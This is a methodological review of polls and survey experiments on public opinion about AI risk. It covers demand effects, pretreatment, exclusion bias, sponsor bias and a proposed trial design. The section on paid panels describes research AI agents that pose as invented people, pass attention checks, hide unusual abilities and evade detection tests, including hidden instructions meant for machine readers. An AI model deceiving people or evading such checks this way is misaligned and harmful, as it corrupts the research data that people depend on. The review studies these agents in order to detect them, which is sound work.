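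Other polls from 2026 show why the wording and the pollster need to stay the same. The February figure in the table comes from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The October figure comes from a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which Bull describes in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reports a YouGov poll from May that used different wording.

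| Date in 2026 | Pollster | AI is advancing or developing too fast |
|---|---|---|
| February 17–23 | Pew | 63% |
| May | YouGov, different wording | 71% |
| May 29–June 1 | YouGov | 65% |
| July 25–27 | YouGov | 63% |
| October 8 (published) | AP-NORC | 64% |

YouGov's two polls before the incident differ by 6 points, three times the change from just before it to just after. The difference between the 71% from May and the 63% from July therefore does not show that the incident reassured people.

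The question about speed may also be a poor measure of what people learned from the incident. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published in September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The incident could plausibly have raised that fear, but a single poll can't show whether it did.

### When few people have heard the news

People in Engagious's August focus groups reacted strongly to the Hugging Face incident, but most had not heard of it beforehand, so a national poll could still show almost no change.

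Suppose a quarter of Americans had heard of the incident by late July. About 65% already thought AI was advancing too quickly, so only the other 35% could move to that answer. If the news persuaded one in five of those who heard it and did not already agree, the share in a national poll would rise by

0.25 × 0.35 × 0.20 ≈ 1.75 percentage points.

To detect that rise reliably, a pollster would need to survey about 11,600 people before the event and as many after it. If everyone had heard the news, as in the treatment group of an experiment, the rise would be 7 points and about 730 people in each poll would be enough.

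If researchers know what share of people heard the news, they can estimate its average effect on those people by dividing the overall rise by that share. In the example, dividing 1.75 points by 0.25 gives 7 points. This assumes that the event had no effect on anyone else, and an imprecise estimate of the overall rise still gives an imprecise estimate of the effect. YouGov's polls are compatible with no overall rise or with one of up to about 2 points, so if a quarter of people had heard the news, it could have had no effect on them or an effect of up to about 8 points.

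The effect on people who heard the news may also differ from the effect in an experiment. People who learn of an AI incident within days probably follow the subject already. At the Harvard book talk, people who knew the arguments well changed their risk estimates less than people who knew little. If the same is true of incidents, the news first reaches the people it is least likely to persuade, whereas an experiment can also reach people who would never have looked for the news.

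A poll comparing people who have and have not heard of an incident would not solve the problem, since the two groups probably disagreed about AI beforehand. The Annenberg panel offers a better opportunity because its researchers finished most of their interviews before July 16. They could interview the same people again, ask who had heard about Hugging Face, and compare how much each group's views had changed since the summer.

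### Slower changes in 2025 and 2026

Opinion has also changed gradually, without one obvious cause. The sociologist Jones (2026, *Support for AI Development*) has asked a new group of 11 Americans every day since April 2024 how much they support further development of AI. On a scale from −3 to 3, average support fell from 0.99 over the first 30 days to 0.46 over the 30 days ending May 31, 2026. Jones's margin of error of about 0.05 points for each average looks too small, since with about 330 people it should be nearer 0.18, but the fall is still too large to be due to chance.

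Jones estimates that support rose until about April 18, 2025, then fell by 0.98 points a year. The date has a standard error of 19 days, so the turning point could be anywhere from mid-March to late May. Too much happened in those ten weeks for anyone to match the turning point to a single event.

Daily interviews could still help researchers study a sudden change. Comparing the 330 people interviewed in the month before an event with the 330 interviewed in the month after would reliably detect a shift of about 0.36 points. The mock news article on AI's risks that Americans read in May 2024 lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points on a scale of the same length, so the interviews would detect an event that affected everyone as strongly. If such an event reached only a quarter of the public, the average shift would be about 0.17 points. Detecting that would take about four and a half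 months of interviews on each side of the event, long enough for other news to change opinion too.

Other repeated questions show no common trend. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, about the same as the 50% a year earlier. Gallup (2026) found that the share who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over ten years rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026.

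Concern about extinction has both fallen and risen. YouGov (2023) found in November 2023 that 43% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. MarketingProfs reports that the share was 36% in a YouGov poll a year later, and YouGov (2025) found that it had risen since March 2025.

The largest recent change in these surveys is in opposition to data centres. In the Annenberg panel, opposition to building them nearby rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, while the share of people who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a difference that could be due to chance. Protesters held 142 demonstrations against data centres on July 18, according to the Center for AI Safety, but the Annenberg interviews ended the next day, so the demonstrations can explain very little of the rise. Local disputes in earlier months may have had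 more influence, because a nearby data centre affects people whether or not they follow news about AI.

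## How far can the results be trusted?

The largest effects in randomised trials are probably real. One example is the 50-point gap in views of AI's environmental impact between readers of good and bad news. Smaller effects are more doubtful, and most measured effects on risk estimates and policy support are small. Several common flaws can shift an average by 0.1 or 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and a bigger sample doesn't correct this because it reduces only the error due to chance.

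### Demand effects

If people who have just read a warning give worried answers to please the researchers, the warning will look more persuasive than it is.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested how much participants change their answers to please researchers, using five online surveys of more than 12,000 people between January 2017 and April 2018. They repeated well-known political experiments, including one in which people are less willing to attack a country developing nuclear weapons if they read that it is a democracy. They told a random subset of participants what result the researchers expected. If people try to please researchers, the treatment effect should have been larger among those who knew the hypothesis, but it was not.

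Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, the bonus increased the effect of calling the country a democracy by 14 percentage points and the effect in an experiment on welfare by about 5 points. Among people recruited through the survey company Qualtrics, even the bonus made no clear difference.

They also worked out a worst case. People who had correctly guessed the purpose of one experiment showed an effect about 6 points larger in the next, a difference that could be due to chance. About 38% of participants had guessed correctly, so if the whole difference came from a wish to please, it would inflate the average effect by

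0.38 × 6 ≈ 2.3 points.

A demand effect of two or three points hardly matters when the measured effect is 18 points, as it was in these experiments. But Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about existential risk raised ratings of that risk by only 3 to 7% of the scale's range, and the May 2024 news article on AI's risks raised the perceived importance of regulation by 3.5%. In the worst case, demand effects could account for most of these smaller results.

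Other tests also suggest that the problem is usually modest. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) signalled to participants in 11 standard tasks what they wanted them to do. Their estimated limits on the resulting bias averaged 0.13 standard deviations. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) pushed the two groups they were comparing in opposite directions, as a dishonest researcher might. This never eliminated or reversed an effect. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a 2026 review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

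The weak response may be partly due to inattention, which would make it less reassuring, because more attentive participants might try harder to please the researchers. The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) contrasts Mummolo and Peterson's result with the researcher Sood's view that many participants aren't paying attention. Mummolo and Peterson found signs of this themselves, since many people could not pick out the hypothesis minutes after reading it.

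Pre-post studies run by advocates are more exposed than anonymous online trials to people giving the answers they think the researcher wants. People in a pre-post study answer the same question twice, which makes the purpose obvious. At Harvard, the audience spent an hour with both researchers before answering again. In a randomised online trial, each person usually sees one message and never meets the researcher.

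Kestin and Soares also used one-sided tests, which can detect a change in only one direction and roughly halve the p-value. They tested for a rise in most of the familiarity groups but for a fall among the experts, the one group whose average fell. The overall rise would still be significant in a two-sided test. But among people who had heard "a great deal" about the arguments, the p-value would rise from 0.023 to about 0.046, which is only just significant.

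### Pretreatment

In *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments* (2012), the political scientists James Druckman and Thomas Leeper argue that researchers pay too little attention to what participants heard before the study. If participants have already heard an argument and still hold the view it gave them, the experiment measures only the effect of hearing it again, which is small. A result near zero could therefore mean either that the argument doesn't persuade anyone or that it had already persuaded participants before the study began.

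Suppose a warning raises risk estimates by 6 points the first time people read it. Half of that effect fades, and a second reading only restores what has faded. In a trial where nobody has heard the warning before, the effect is 6 points. If half have heard it, the effect is

0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 points,

and if 90% have heard it, only 3.3 points. The warning is the same in all three trials.

What participants have already heard about AI risk matters more as AI fills the news and more people come to see it as a possible cause of extinction. An article that moved readers in 2023 might do much less now, so someone comparing an older result with a newer one might wrongly conclude that the newer message is less persuasive. Earlier exposure can also make a message more effective, since people who have mostly heard that the danger is hype may have more to learn from a warning than people who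 have heard nothing.

No published trial appears to have measured how much pretreatment (earlier exposure to similar messages) reduces the effect of warnings about AI. Researchers could measure this by testing the same article on a new random sample every year and asking participants beforehand what they had heard about AI risk.

### Exclusions after random assignment

Random assignment makes groups comparable only if researchers keep everyone they assigned. The May 2024 experiment removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on its news article, a rule that could not exclude anyone in the control group.

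Such a rule could create an apparent effect where there is none. Suppose each group starts with 1,200 people, a third of them impatient, and the article doesn't change anyone's support for regulation.

| | People | Mean support for regulation (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient people in each group | 800 | 5.6 |
| Impatient people in each group | 400 | 5.0 |
| Control group, with everyone kept | 1,200 | 5.4 |
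| Article group, with impatient people removed | 800 | 5.6 |

The article seems to raise support by 0.2 points, almost exactly the 0.21 that the experiment found. This requires patient people's support for regulation to be only 0.6 points higher than impatient people's, about a third of a standard deviation. If impatient people supported regulation more, the rule would instead hide part of a real effect.

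The experiment's larger results can be trusted much more. Removing a third of the readers could have produced the 0.67-point fall in support for developing AI only if patient and impatient people differed by 2 points, which is more than a full standard deviation.

Researchers can avoid the problem by testing attention before they assign anyone to a group, then keeping everyone they assign. This makes the measured effect smaller, because some people won't read the article. If the article moves readers by 0.3 points and a third of the group skips it, the average effect is 0.2 points. But that average is an unbiased estimate of the effect of showing people the article.

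### Paid panels and automated respondents

Many of the trials recruited people through websites that pay them to answer surveys. People who click at random to collect the money make a message look less effective, while an AI agent answering the survey can make the message look more effective if it reads it and works out what the researchers expect.

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini model to build an AI agent that answers online surveys. He gave it an invented age, income, education and party for each survey, and it kept its answers consistent with them. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. It usually declined tasks that would have revealed unusual abilities, such as writing computer code. Each survey cost about $0.05 to complete, while a typical survey pays respondents $1.50.

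Westwood also gave the agent the experiment on attacking a country with a nuclear programme. The agent correctly guessed the hypothesis in over 84% of trials, and its answers fitted that hypothesis far better than people's did. Calling the country a democracy had an effect 24 points larger on the agent than on Mummolo and Peterson's human sample. In the welfare experiment, the effect on the agent was only 3 points larger than the effect on people.

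A small number of agents could distort a trial of a warning about AI. Suppose that 5% of the answers in the treatment group come from agents, and that the warning makes each agent answer three points higher on a seven-point scale. Agents in the control group have no warning to respond to. The agents then add

0.05 × 3 = 0.15 points

to the measured effect. A true effect of 0.06 points among people would look like one of about 0.21. If the same 5% had clicked at random, a true effect of 0.20 would have shrunk only to 0.19.

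The distortion depends on how many agents there are. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five that caught many agents but few people. Some tests measured how participants typed, and others hid instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. The table shows how many participants failed.

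| Source of participants | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 37.0% | 41.0% |

Failing a test does not prove that a participant was an AI agent, because a person who pastes in text from a chatbot may also fail. The tests could also miss a very good agent. An expert who knew all the tests built one that was never caught, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run, while the survey paid $1.

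Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood never tested whether an agent could survive in a real panel, where companies check identities and follow each account over time. They also want researchers to distinguish autonomous agents from people who use AI to help with their answers. Such help seems common. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the researcher Litman traced many apparent bots to people abroad with poor English who were answering surveys for money.

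AI agents are probably not a major problem for trials from 2018 to 2024, because agents as capable as Westwood's were not yet cheap and widely available. Trials from 2025 onwards are more exposed, and trials about AI may be the most exposed. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, participants who failed the tests rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than other participants did. If people who let AI answer for them also like AI in general, their answers will make the public look less worried about AI than it is.

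### Unstable answers and missing results

Probability estimates depend on the answer format, and a few extreme answers can dominate the average. If seven people in a sample of 500 go from 1% to 100% and everyone else gives the same answer as before, the mean rises by 1.4 percentage points, slightly more than the average rise in the AI Impacts survey. In a randomised trial, these effects mostly add noise, which researchers can limit by giving everyone the same answer format and also reporting how many people crossed a chosen threshold, such as 10%.

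Testing many outcomes produces false positives. If a trial compares four useless messages with a control group on five questions, and the 20 tests are independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values for this, but readers can't make the same adjustment when researchers report only the outcomes that worked.

Results are also lost when researchers never publish a study at all. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) followed 221 experiments accepted by a shared American survey programme, so they knew about the failures as well as the successes. Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than those that found nothing, mainly because researchers often didn't write up null results. If work on AI risk follows the same pattern, the published effects are too large on average. Campaign groups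 have even less reason than academics to write up a message that failed.

### Sponsors with a stake in the answer

Much of the research on AI warnings comes from organisations that want the public to be more worried, and some polls come from groups that want faster development. Random assignment stops a sponsor from influencing who reads a message. The sponsor can still choose a weak opposing argument or a convenient question, or publish only some of the results, as FrameWorks Institute did.

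Research on survey fraud allows a rare comparison between researchers with a stake in the results and independent ones. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study funded by Prolific, which sells access to survey participants. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not written by a human, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. University researchers led by Zhang found failure rates of 6% to 41%.

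Prolific's interest may not explain the gap. Its researchers used a different detection tool and recruited people with high approval ratings, and 2.4% of the people Zhang and colleagues tested in person also failed. But Westwood points out that Prolific has not let outsiders examine its tool. A sponsored study deserves more trust when the researchers have the right to publish whatever they find, as Coppock and colleagues had with the Cato Institute, and when outsiders can see the questions and data.

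### Forced attention

Participants in a trial read things they would not otherwise read, so a message can appear to have more effect than it would in a newspaper. Even paid participants sometimes skim what they are given, as some did with the May 2024 article.

Suppose 20% of the public would open an article on AI risk. They already follow the subject, so it raises their risk estimate by only 2 points. The other 80% would scroll past, but would move by 7 points if someone made them read it. A trial that makes everyone read would find

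0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 7 = 6 points.

If a newspaper published the article and everyone could open it, the average rise would be 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. The trial's result would be correct for a school lesson or a jury, where people have to listen, but 15 times too large for a newspaper. The gap would be smaller if the people who choose to read were the easiest to persuade.

### A better trial

A trial with 6,000 people could address most of these objections. Researchers would recruit them by post from a random list of addresses, as Westwood suggests for studies that need reliable data, because an AI agent can't easily join such a sample. A week before the experiment, participants would answer questions about AI mixed with questions on other subjects, say what they had already heard about AI risk, and pick the headlines they would normally open. The researchers would also run attention and AI-detection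 tests at this stage, before assigning anyone to a group.

They would then randomly divide the participants into four groups of 1,500:

| Group | What people read |
|---|---|
| Control | An article of the same length on an unrelated subject |
| Warning | One of three articles on catastrophic risk from AI |
| Scepticism | One of three articles that call the danger exaggerated |
| Both | One warning and one sceptical article, in random order |

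Campaigners would write the warnings and sceptics would write the replies, so neither side could complain that its case was put weakly. Three articles on each side would make the result depend less on any one writer. An independent team would register its analysis plan in advance, include every participant it had assigned to a group, and publish the results whatever they were.

The main outcome would be support for one specific policy, such as compulsory safety tests before companies release powerful AI systems. Participants would also give a risk estimate, rate their concern and divide a small sum of real money among charities, including one that works on AI safety and one that opposes AI regulation. The researchers would report effects separately for people who would normally have opened such an article, to show how much forced attention matters.

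Asking people about AI beforehand could encourage them to repeat their earlier answers. *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments* warns that the original evidence against this effect came from experienced survey takers. The week's delay and the unrelated questions should make the earlier answers harder to remember.

Four weeks later, the researchers would ask everyone the same questions again without mentioning the articles. The table shows the smallest effects the trial could reliably detect if people's earlier answers correlate at 0.7 with their answers just after reading and at 0.6 with their answers four weeks later, and if 70% of people return.

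| Comparison | Smallest detectable effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| One article against the control group, just after reading | 0.07 |
| Whether one side's article weakens the other's, just after reading | 0.10 |
| One article against the control group, four weeks later | 0.10 |

For risk estimates with a standard deviation of 30 points, 0.07 standard deviations is about 2.2 points. Detecting an effect of 1.3 points would take about 4,300 people per group.
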